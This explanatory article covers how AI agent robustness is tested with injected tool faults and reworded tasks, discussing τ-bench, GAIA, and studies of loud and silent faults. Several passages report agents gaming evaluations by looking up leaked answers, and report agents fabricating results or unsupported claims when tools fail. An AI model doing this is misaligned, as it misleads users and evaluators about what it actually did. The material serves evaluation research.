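# Testing AI agents with injected faults and reworded tasks: how robustness is measured and when a perturbation is valid

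## What a perturbation test is and what it compares

A perturbation test measures how well an AI agent copes with small changes in its working conditions. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks, runs it again on the same tasks with one thing deliberately changed, and compares the two success rates. The change, or perturbation, might be a booking service that times out, a date that arrives in another format, or a customer who uses different words for the same request. All of these happen every day in live services, and a success rate from undisturbed tasks gives little idea of how the agent will handle them.

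An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools over several steps, together with the software that runs it, often called a scaffold. The model itself only produces text. The scaffold gives it a list of tools, which are ordinary programs such as a flight search or a payment function. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and passes the conversation back to the model, which writes either another call or a reply to the user. The loop ends when the user has nothing more to ask or the agent reaches its step limit.

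### A flight from New York to Seattle

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete run of one airline task, and nearly every kind of perturbation could be applied somewhere in it. The customer, Mia Li, wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and she wants the cheapest if there are several options. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She hopes to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card.

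The agent asks for her user ID and calls a tool that returns her profile, which lists gold membership, certificates worth $100 and $250, and two cards. A search for direct flights finds two, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and she turns both down. A search for one-stop flights finds four connections through Atlanta. Two leave at 7 a.m., one of them for $204, but that is also too early for her. The evening connections cost $255 and $261, and she takes the $255 one. Airline policy allows one certificate per reservation and gives gold members three free bags in economy. The agent calls the booking tool with both flights, three free bags, $250 from the certificate and $5 from the card.

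That makes four tool calls, and only the last one changes the airline's database. The conversation could have gone many other ways and still ended in the same reservation.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with an automatic rule for scoring each run. Mia Li's booking belongs to τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final database and that the agent's replies contain, as literal strings, any facts the customer needed. The run succeeds only if both checks pass. Scoring by the final state of the environment is called an end-state check, and it works only if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than forty times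 and rewrote the customer instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They acknowledge that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy, for example by acting without the customer's confirmation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also criticizes simulated customers, describing them in its subtitle as "unreliable proxies for human users".

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) makes scoring easy in another way, by giving each of its 466 questions one short answer. One question asks how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The agent has to find the right page and copy the number, which is 90. The benchmark sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty. Harder ones come with images or spreadsheets, or need long chains of searches and calculations. The scoring program tidies the format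 of the agent's answer, then compares it with the stored one almost character by character. It does not check how the agent found the answer, so a number copied from a leaked answer sheet gets full credit.

The third test bed is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, built to rank models on function calling (also called tool use). Its multi-turn part has 200 conversations over eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel service. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read through its scoring code. The user's lines come from a fixed script. After each turn, the scorer compares the state of the services with the state a reference solution leaves, and checks whether the agent's results include the reference results. It does not penalize extra calls,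 which suits fault injection because an agent can retry a failed call. An agent that asks a question before acting, for example before deleting a file, fails the turn because the script has no reply. Some conversations also withhold a function or a parameter, and the agent should then make no call until the user supplies what is missing. A lower score on those conversations is not a perturbation result in the sense above, because the right answer has changed along with the task.

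### Where the method comes from

Fault injection and task rewording are both older than AI agents. Fault injection comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering for systems people must be able to rely on, such as flight controllers and telephone exchanges. Engineers corrupt memory, cut a network link or make a function return an error at a chosen moment, then watch whether the system recovers. Recovery code rarely runs in normal operation, so ordinary tests barely exercise it.

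Chaos engineering injects faults into live systems. Netflix made it famous around 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. A full chaos experiment starts with a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that start each second. Engineers expose one group of users or servers to the fault, keep another as a control, and compare the measure between the two groups.

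Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, is a way to test programs when nobody knows the correct output in advance. A tester who has no independent value for the sine of 1.3 can still run the program on both 1.3 and π − 1.3 and compare the results, because sin(*x*) equals sin(π − *x*). Such a rule, which states how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way, is called a metamorphic relation. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues applied the idea to language software in 2020 with CheckList, a set of testing templates. Its invariance tests make an edit that should not change the answer. For example, if a program rates a tweet about an airline as positive, replacing Chicago with Dallas should not make the rating negative.

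An agent needs both fault injection and invariance tests because it depends on other services, which can fail, and reads ordinary language, in which the same request can be worded many ways. Fault injection breaks the flight search without changing Mia Li's request, to see whether the agent retries or finds another way. An invariance test rewords her request while the search works as usual, to see whether she still ends up on the same flights. An agent could easily pass one test and fail the other, because code that retries a search after a timeout doesn't help it understand a customer who writes "11ish or later".

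### The comparison

The agent has to be the same in both conditions, and that means the same model version, prompt, scaffold and step limit, since a change in any of them could move the score by itself. The tasks have to be the same too. Results on the unchanged tasks with working tools form the clean baseline. The simplest summary is the robustness ratio:

robustness ratio = accuracy under perturbation ÷ clean accuracy

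Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks in the clean condition and 72% when some of its tool calls fail. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90, so the agent keeps 90% of its success rate under faults. Any tasks it fails in the clean condition but completes under faults offset some of the tasks lost to faults.

An agent that falls from 40% to 36% also scores 0.90, although it lost four percentage points and not eight. That is deliberate. The ratio asks what share of its ability an agent keeps, so a weak agent is not marked down a second time for tasks it fails anyway. The price is that a ratio means little without the clean accuracy beside it. (Published scores usually cap the ratio at 1.)

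### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest worked example. This Princeton study, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from March 2024 to May 2026. The tasks are 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study excludes the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Within each benchmark, every model uses the same scaffold.

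| Condition | What changes | Setting | How it could look in Mia Li's booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | Nothing | Five runs per task | The booking as described above |
| Rewording | The instruction | Five rewordings per task | "one way nyc to seattle may 20, nothing before 11am pls" |
| Fault injection | The tools' responses | 20% fault rate | The search for one-stop flights times out |
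| Format change | The layout of data and tool parameters | Medium intensity | A departure at 19:00:00 arrives as 7:00 PM |

The five clean runs are needed because an agent does not behave exactly the same way each time. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still differed between runs because of factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Without the repeats, a tester could mistake this variation for an effect of the perturbation.

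The study covers only natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks such as a web page with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. A high ratio in these tests is therefore not evidence that an agent is secure. An attacker looks for the one change that does the most damage, whereas tests with random timeouts or casually worded requests estimate the effect of ordinary trouble.

Robustness is one of four properties in the study. The others are consistency (whether repeated runs agree), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often and how badly it breaks rules). The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The study excludes safety from this score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

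Reliability has risen much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely moved on GAIA. Most of the room for improvement is in consistency and predictability, so this should not be read as a finding about robustness in particular. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, the 15 agents score 0.84 to 0.99 on robustness, 0.69 to 0.84 on consistency, and 0.43 to 0.84 on predictability. The robustness ratio also needs to be read alongside its baseline. The least accurate agent has a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults, but it completes only 16.7% of its tasks, so its success rate had little room to fall.

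How much the slow rise in reliability matters is open to argument. An agent that got everything right would be reliable by definition, so improving accuracy could eventually solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Until then, two agents with equal accuracy can differ a great deal in practice if one always fails on the same known tasks and the other fails at random. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that reliability can rise more slowly than accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. A straight line through their early results would have reached full reliability in about three years, but they doubt that progress will be linear because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the one from 90% to 99%.

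The dashboard lists no models beyond the 15 in the final paper. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. By November 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych were using Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 to label data, so the published scores are for models that now have successors.

Princeton published a list of repairs to the test, and some of them concern the clean baseline. In earlier GAIA runs, the agent could open a file that held the correct answer, and in many cases it went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer can do so just as well after the task is reworded, so it will seem robust without having solved the task. A missing software component had also made every task with an Excel file fail, so perturbing those tasks could not lower the score.

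### When a drop means something

A lower score under perturbation shows that the agent is fragile only if the perturbation was valid, which is the central difficulty of the method. Suppose a rewording of Mia Li's instruction loses the rule about 11 a.m. The best choice is now the direct flight at 1 a.m., which costs $100, but the scoring program still accepts only the $255 connection through Atlanta. An agent that books the direct flight has followed the new instruction, yet the test records a failure. This is a false alarm, a failure counted against the agent although the test caused it. Faults raise the same problem. If the booking tool stays down for the entire run, no agent could make the reservation, so the failure is not evidence that this agent is fragile. A test can also give an agent undeserved credit for surviving a fault, as when the scaffold retries a failed search and succeeds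 before the model sees any error. The ratio alone cannot distinguish these cases from a real weakness or a real recovery.

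## Injecting tool failures that announce themselves

A fault injector is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and makes some of the tool calls fail on purpose. The simplest faults to inject are loud ones, in which the agent receives an explicit error, such as a timeout or a web server's error code. Loud faults are easy to notice because the error arrives in place of the result, so the test measures how the agent responds. It can try again, find another way to get the same result, or tell the user that it is stuck.

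### How an injector works

The tester wraps each tool in a function with the same name and the same inputs. The agent calls the wrapper as if it were the tool, so nobody has to rewrite the agent. On every call, the wrapper follows the same steps:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the fault rate, for example 0.2.
2. If the number is 0.2 or higher, it runs the real tool and returns the true result.
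3. If the number is lower, it picks a fault type from a weighted list.
4. It returns an error of that type in place of a result, and records the fault in a log.

Lewandowska uses almost exactly this procedure in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a workshop paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Mia Li's booking takes four tool calls. At a fault rate of 20% per call, all four succeed in 41% of runs (0.8⁴), and the agent meets at least one error in the other 59%.

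### The Princeton faults

Rabanser and colleagues also set the fault rate at 20%, and their injector chooses among seven fault types. They describe these types as common in live services but give no source for the percentages.

| Fault | Share of injected faults | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% | A timeout error |
| Server error | 25% | Code 500, "Internal Server Error" |
| Rate limit | 20% | Code 429, "Too Many Requests" |
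| Network error | 15% | A refused or failed connection |
| Partial failure | 5% | Incomplete or truncated data |
| Invalid response | 3% | Data that a program cannot parse |
| Empty response | 2% | Nothing |

The last three, 10% of the total, may come without an error message. Garbled data is usually easy to spot, but an empty response can look like the result of a search that found no flights, so it is close to a silent fault.

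### Retries inside the wrapper

After choosing a fault, the Princeton wrapper makes up to three attempts to recover on its own, according to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The attempts succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, in that order, and the wrapper pauses for a fraction of a second after each failure. If an attempt succeeds, the wrapper runs the real tool and returns the true result, so the agent never learns that anything went wrong. The agent receives the error only if all three attempts fail.

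Out of 1,000 tool calls, the wrapper selects about 200 for a fault. Its first attempt rescues 60 of them and leaves 140. The second rescues 70 and leaves 70, and the third rescues 49. That leaves 21 errors for the agent, a rate of 2.1% and not 20%:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Over a task with ten tool calls, the agent has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.979¹⁰) of seeing at least one fault. Without the hidden retries, the chance would be about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

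The paper's prose gives the same recovery probabilities but leaves the retries to the agent: "The agent may retry the operation". That would test recovery, because an agent that didn't retry would be left with the error. In the pseudocode, the retries happen regardless of the agent. The 2.1% figure follows the pseudocode as printed, and the team's code on GitHub may work differently. The paper also mentions a general setting of up to three retries for temporary failures. If that setting also applies to injected errors, even fewer of them reach the model.

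Hidden retries can be realistic, since many client libraries for web services repeat a failed request before reporting an error. But they should count towards an agent's robustness only if they are part of its own scaffold, and here the testing software performs them for every agent.

### Scores close to 1

Princeton's dashboard breaks the robustness scores down by benchmark, though for fewer agents than the 15 in the final paper. Its *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers 13 agents on the 26 checked airline tasks. Seven agents have a perfect fault score of 1.00, five score between 0.95 and 0.98, and one scores 0.81. The lowest scorer completes 42.3% of tasks in the clean condition, so its 0.81 ratio amounts to a loss of only eight percentage points, or about two tasks.

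The GAIA scores are more spread out. Of the 12 agents in Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, four score 1.00, four score between 0.93 and 0.99, and four score between 0.77 and 0.88. The four lowest scorers are also weak in the clean condition, where each completes less than 35% of the questions.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that robustness to faults has "largely saturated" and that most models recover reliably from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses. In their essay, they contrast this with the same models' trouble with reworded instructions. They add that their tests cover only a narrow range of disruptions and don't include, for example, a new version of a tool's interface or a reorganized database.

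The arithmetic suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that the agents seldom met a fault. With the hidden retries, an agent that failed every task in which an error reached it, but otherwise performed as usual, would still keep 0.979⁴, or 92%, of its accuracy on tasks with four calls, and 81% on tasks with ten. Without the retries, it would keep 41% and 11%. So with retries, the full range from no recovery to perfect recovery on ten-call tasks lies between 81% and 100% of normal accuracy, and run-to-run variation obscures part of that range.

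There is even less evidence on malformed responses, meaning those that are truncated, unparseable or empty. If each of the 26 airline tasks took ten calls, one pass through them would give the agent about five visible errors, and more likely than not, none of these would be a malformed response. Five passes would produce only about three malformed responses, too few to support a claim about how well models recover from them.

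### Tests that deliver every error

The conclusion could still be right, and there is some support for it from tests without hidden retries. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for replaying agent runs with faults added, changes the response that a tool call returns to the agent. Its evaluation covers five agent configurations and includes ten cases for each of four faults in tool execution. Two configurations built on Google's Gemini passed all 40 cases. Those built on DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini passed 39 each, and one built on Meta's Llama passed only 26. Most of these agents cope well with loud faults, then, but the Llama result shows that a test can expose a weak agent when the errors get through. (With faults in the quality of the data, the average pass rate was only about half.)

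Lewandowska's results are less encouraging, but they come from older models. GPT-4 Turbo is the strongest of them, and ToolLLaMA-7B and Gorilla-7B are small open models trained for tool use. The tasks come from ToolBench, a large collection of real programming interfaces, and WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | No faults | 10% fault rate | 20% | 30% | 50% |
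|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5 | 78.2 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 58.7 |
| ToolLLaMA-7B | 75.8 | 65.4 | 58.9 | 52.1 | 40.5 |
| Gorilla-7B | 71.2 | 58.7 | 51.2 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

At the 20% fault rate, which is also Princeton's nominal rate, GPT-4 Turbo has a robustness ratio of 0.87, meaning it lost 13% of its successes. It averages 3.8 steps per task when nothing goes wrong, so more than half of its tasks should have contained a fault, and it must have recovered fairly often. Gorilla-7B, with a ratio of 0.72, recovered much less often.

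These numbers need some caution, because the paper credits several well-known works to the wrong authors and one of its tables can't be right as labelled. The table sorts the agents' failures into six kinds and gives each as a share of all injected faults, but the shares total 100% even though agents recovered from some of the faults. They make sense only as shares of the faults that agents handled badly or could not overcome. On that reading, the most common problem was a wrong diagnosis of the error (24%). In 18% of cases the agent treated an error code as valid data and carried on, and in 15% it kept repeating the same failed call. It stopped and explained the problem in only 8%.

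*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) applies a version of the same test to agents that operate a web browser. The researchers put a proxy, a program that relays and can alter network traffic, between the agent's browser and the websites. The proxy can return a connection error or a server error instead of a page, or hold back a page's scripts for ten seconds so that some buttons don't work. The researchers wanted the agent to refresh the page, as a person would. They used more than 1,400 tasks from three web benchmarks, mostly with GPT-4o, and success rates dropped significantly. They also ran the agents with the proxy but no faults, which is a sensible control because a proxy can slow or break a page by itself.

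### One-off and lasting faults

In both the Princeton injector and Lewandowska's, the wrapper makes a new random draw on each call to determine whether it fails. At a 20% fault rate, a retry succeeds 80% of the time and three calls in a row fail less than 1% of the time, so the test mostly measures whether the agent retries. If a fault lasts for the whole run, retrying is useless, and the agent has to find a substitute for the tool or tell the user that it cannot finish.

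*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) tested lasting faults on five small problems, such as splitting a restaurant bill with a 15% tip. The agent had a calculator and, for some problems, search or date tools. Three OpenAI models each did 15 runs per fault type.

- When the tool refused the connection, the agents were right in 31 of 45 runs. They often switched to another plan, but the trivia question (who discovered gravity, and how many years ago?) needed today's date. Without the date tool, two of the three models assumed that the year was 2023.
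- When the tool was slow but did eventually respond, they were right in all 45 runs.
- When the tool hung and never responded, they were right in only 15 runs, and 28 runs hit the 60-second limit.

Iannillo checked the logs of the 15 correct runs with a hanging tool and found that the agent had never called the tool in any of them. It had done the sum itself. That may be a good way to avoid trouble, but these runs cannot count as recoveries because the agent never encountered the fault.

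In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how long faults last in live services. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified the threads, and 13,824 reports of failures were clear enough to use. Of these, 91.3% concerned permanent faults, which persist until somebody repairs them, 8.0% concerned intermittent faults, and only 0.75% concerned one-off faults. The researchers warn that such reports over-represent persistent problems, presumably because few people report a glitch that has already gone away. The true share of one-off faults must therefore be higher, but these data don't show by how much.

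They then injected faults into 450 runs, in the reported proportions, using two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model in three agent frameworks. Another language model scored task completion, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished more than 90% of the runs, so they usually gave a poor answer rather than crashing. The larger model was no more robust than the smaller one.

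That 60% drop is far larger than any in the Princeton results, but the two are hard to compare. About a fifth of these faults were silent, the models are weaker than the best in the Princeton study, and a permanently broken tool can make a task impossible for any agent. The 60% figure also includes 55 runs in which no fault occurred, often because the agent made no tool calls. Without those runs, the drop is 67%.

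### Where faults fall and how often

Random placement spreads faults over the whole run, including places the tester would not have thought to check, but it often leaves important calls untested. In Mia Li's booking, only the last call changes the airline's database, and at a 20% fault rate it goes through undisturbed in four runs out of five. Fixed placement guarantees a fault there. The tester should attach the fault to the booking tool by name rather than to a call number, because agents may make different numbers of searches before booking. The proxy of Kara and colleagues has similar rules for web pages, such as breaking a particular address on the first visit or on every third visit.

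Another drawback of setting a fault rate per call is that longer runs contain more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points this out for tasks with many steps, and the same applies to agents that make more calls. Suppose one agent books a flight in four calls and a more careful one takes ten because it double-checks everything. At a fault rate of 20% per call, the quick agent meets a fault in 59% of its runs and the careful one in 89%. Fixing the random seed, so that the same draws come up each time, helps only while the two agents make the same calls.

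Testers use fault rates much higher than a live service would tolerate because they need enough faults from a limited number of runs. A robustness ratio measured at a 20% fault rate therefore doesn't predict performance in ordinary use. High rates also make agents use more steps. At a fault rate of 30%, Gorilla-7B's average rose from 4.2 steps per task to 6.8, and with a tight step limit some agents would fail only because they ran out of steps.

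### The error itself

The agent has only the text of an error to go on, so the wording is part of the test. "Too Many Requests" suggests that the agent should wait and try again, whereas "Internal Server Error" doesn't indicate what to do. A hanging tool returns no text, so the agent can react only if the scaffold cuts the call off after a set time and reports a timeout. Users may see the error too. In five of the 15 runs with an unreachable tool, the smallest model in Iannillo's study gave the raw programming error as its answer.

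The tester also has to decide whether the real tool runs before the error comes back. In both the Princeton pseudocode and Lewandowska's algorithm, the error replaces the call, so no booking is made and retrying is always safe. With a real timeout, the airline's server may have created the reservation and charged the card before the connection dropped. An agent that immediately repeats the call, which succeeds in these tests, would then book Mia Li onto the same flights twice. To test for this, the injector would have to run the booking tool before returning a timeout. τ-bench's end-state check would then catch the duplicate reservation.

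## Injecting wrong results that look correct

A silent fault gives the agent a wrong result in the normal format, with no error message. In Mia Li's booking, the flight search could list the evening connection at $350 when the true fare is $255. The agent has to work out from the result itself that something is wrong before it can retry or look elsewhere.

### Three ways to make a silent fault

The simplest way is to edit the result. The wrapper runs the real tool, then changes the output before passing it on, keeping the same fields and types. The injector in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) changes a number by 20 to 60 percent, drops an item from a list or replaces a field. If it dropped the $255 connection from Mia Li's search results, she would pay $261 for the other evening flight. The airline's own records would stay correct.

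A tester can also change the tool call instead of its result. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) lets the agent write its call and then swaps one argument before the tool runs. An agent that asks for the weather in London gets an accurate report for Manchester. If the call changes a database, the error stays in the database. For example, changing 20 May to 21 May in a booking call would leave the airline with a reservation for the wrong day.

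The third way is to report success for an update that never happened. The wrapper returns a confirmation and a reservation number but never runs the booking tool. The agent could find out only by looking up the reservation afterwards, and if it didn't, the end-state check would fail the run. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar fault, in which the response confirms a booking but leaves the booking ID empty. The empty field could alert the agent, so a more convincing fake would include an ID.

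### Noticing, replanning and recovering

Kraishan ran 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard under five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a silently corrupted result. Each faulty run had one fault, and timeouts and corruptions affected a single call, so a retry could succeed. The six models form three matched pairs, from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair has a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies, and an "instruct" model, which replies without that phase. Every model did each task twice under each condition, for 1,440 runs. The Claude pair did another 480 with an extra line in the prompt, which brings the total to 1,920. (Kraishan left out 226 runs in which the fault never fired.)

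A success rate lumps together agents that fail for different reasons. An agent that never saw the problem needs a check on its tool results, whereas one that saw it and found no way round needs a backup tool or better planning. Kraishan therefore measured three things separately:

- **Noticing:** the agent's next message treats the result as a problem.
- **Replanning:** the agent's next action uses a different tool or different inputs from the call that failed.
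- **Recovery:** the run leaves the environment in the same state as a clean run of the same model on the same task.

Noticing is the hardest to score because it depends on how someone reads the agent's words. A language model labelled the runs. It was given one tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but not whether the run had a fault. Kraishan then labelled 100 runs by hand without seeing the model's labels. The first scheme had separate labels for agents that acknowledged a problem and agents that noticed an oddity but explained it away, and the model's labels often differed from Kraishan's on which of the two applied. Kraishan reduced the question to whether the agent treated the result as a problem. On the 92 runs that both had labelled, their labels matched 85.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement,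 so the labels are usable but noisy.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the fault in 91.3% of runs across the three explicit errors. The rates for the three errors are almost identical even though the errors call for different responses, which suggests that agents react mainly to the error message. Without a message, the rate drops by 32.5 percentage points.

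The 58.8% for silent corruption overstates how often the agents detected it, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded and the result was correct. If agents that would report a problem with a correct result also report one when that result is corrupted, the corruption could make a difference only in the other 73.2% of runs. It did so in 32% of all runs (58.8% minus 26.8%), or about 44% of those where it could. The same calculation for explicit errors gives 88%.

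However, an agent may miss a corruption because it lacks the information to detect it. It can reject a fuel reading that exceeds the size of the tank, but it has no grounds to reject a fare that is 37% too high unless it has seen the correct one. Kraishan's automatic edits can produce errors of both kinds, so a 100% detection rate would not be a fair target.

Recovery, by contrast, clearly fell only when a tool was missing. The other faults changed it no more than ordinary run-to-run variation would. Silent corruption looks almost harmless by this measure because the agent often only reads the corrupted value and passes it on. If Mia Li asks what her flight costs and the agent repeats a corrupted price of $350, the airline's database is unaffected. An end-state check alone therefore misses much of the harm from silent faults. τ-bench's second check, which looks for required facts in the agent's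 replies, would catch some of it.

Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover from it. Across all faults, they recovered in 55.6% of runs when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't. This comparison is misleading because agents often miss silent corruption, which rarely disturbs the end state anyway. Within a single type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but the link weakened when Kraishan also accounted for the model. Part of the link may exist because better models are better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

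### Whether reasoning helps

In 450 matched pairs of faulty runs, reasoning models detected the fault 9.3 percentage points less often than their instruct counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often. Kraishan suggests that the extra reasoning helps more with finding another course of action than with checking a value.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. Much of the difference comes from the Qwen pair, where the reasoning model noticed 16.6 points less often and replanned 17.8 points more often. The gap in noticing between the DeepSeek models was only 4 points, well within chance. The same pattern could also arise because the coding covers only what the agent wrote. A reasoning model that spotted the oddity while thinking, then tried something else without mentioning it, would be scored as having replanned without noticing.

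Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents with and without written reasoning before each action. Without it, the share of faulty runs that ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This is compatible with Kraishan's finding, because Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning altogether, whereas Kraishan's instruct models were told to work step by step and could reason in their ordinary messages. Some reasoning before acting seems to help, but there is no sign that a dedicated reasoning model adds further protection.

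### A wrong argument in the first call

Gurram traced silent errors through to the agents' final answers. The agents answered questions and made bookings with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In each faulty run, after the agent wrote its first tool call, the injector replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as another city, another patient's number, a related drug or a date 180 days away. The agent therefore could not refuse the bad argument. It could only notice that the result didn't match its request and repeat the call.

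Gurram paired each faulty run with a clean run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs from seven models, most of them older, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Because the tools were simulated, a scoring program could recompute the correct result. It checked which calls ran and with which arguments, whether the final state was right, and whether the correct result supported the values in the reply.

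The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that agents completed correctly in the clean condition, 286 went wrong after the swap. Another 47 went from wrong to right, which shows that single runs vary even without a swap.

In 157 of the 286 new failures, the agent never made the call with the right argument. In 135 of those, its answer also contained values that the correct result did not support, such as Manchester's temperature given for London. Among the other failures, the agent left out a required call in 48, refused the task in 39, and claimed a result or action that no tool had delivered in 27. A refusal may sometimes be a sensible reaction to a result about the wrong patient, but the scoring counts it as a failure. Few agents noticed the mismatch and repeated the call correctly.

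The effect was larger in the 376 pairs where all the agent's calls in the faulty condition ran without a validation error. In those pairs, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This usefully describes what happens when a wrong argument passes validation, but Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the injection, so they are not a fair sample of all tasks.

The faults hardly changed the results of two models, but neither model was robust. Both usually failed to run the tools, and a fault in a tool can't affect an agent that doesn't use it, as with the hanging calculator in the previous section. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 faulty runs. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the scaffold accepted the answer without running the call. It was wrong about 95% of the time both with and without faults. GPT-4o mini mostly wrote calls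 that failed validation or made no calls.

The measured effect of a fault also depends on how answers are scored. When three language models judged the same pairs by majority vote, the error rate appeared to rise by only 2.5 points. The judges had reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which do not contain the correct temperature, so they could not recognize a plausible wrong one. The first two versions of Gurram's paper relied on such judges. The current version withdraws several of the earlier claims, including an estimate that an injected error has a probability of about 0.62 of reaching the final answer. The size of the effect in the new figures may not carry over to other software, because the scaffold did not show agents the names of the tools' parameters, which caused many failed calls.

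### Errors that an agent could catch

ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, avoids undetectable errors by requiring that common sense be enough to expose each corrupted result. A language model generated these results, which include a negative price, a count of ten above an empty list, and Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing. The benchmark has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and each fault is either explicit or silent, and either one-off or lasting. An agent recovers if it retries after a one-off fault or works around a lasting one. If no workaround exists, it should stop and explain why.

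The table shows average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt that warned them about faulty tools.

| Type of fault | One-off | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Silent corruption | 28% | 18% |

The gap between explicit and silent faults is 37 percentage points, averaged over one-off and lasting faults. This strengthens Kraishan's result, because these agents failed to deal with errors that a reader could have spotted. The gap is smaller for lasting faults mainly because agents were bad at working around lasting explicit faults too.

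Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with about 18 points more success on clean tasks but only 5 points more recovery. This is weak evidence of a trend, since the six models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

The warning helped some models much more than others. On tasks with one-off silent faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. These two models could evidently recognize a bad result but seldom looked for one unprompted. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained only about one percentage point, and MiniMax-M2.7 gained nothing. For lasting faults, some of the improvement may occur because the warning also allows the agent to stop and report a step that cannot be done. The ordinary prompt orders it to complete every part of the task.

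*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result with a broken calculator. It gave models simple sums together with wrong calculator results. For (2 + 3) × 5, which is 25, the calculator returned 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short note that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

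Kraishan's extra prompt line had no such effect. It instructed the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate rose by 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, and both changes could be due to chance. For silent corruption alone, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

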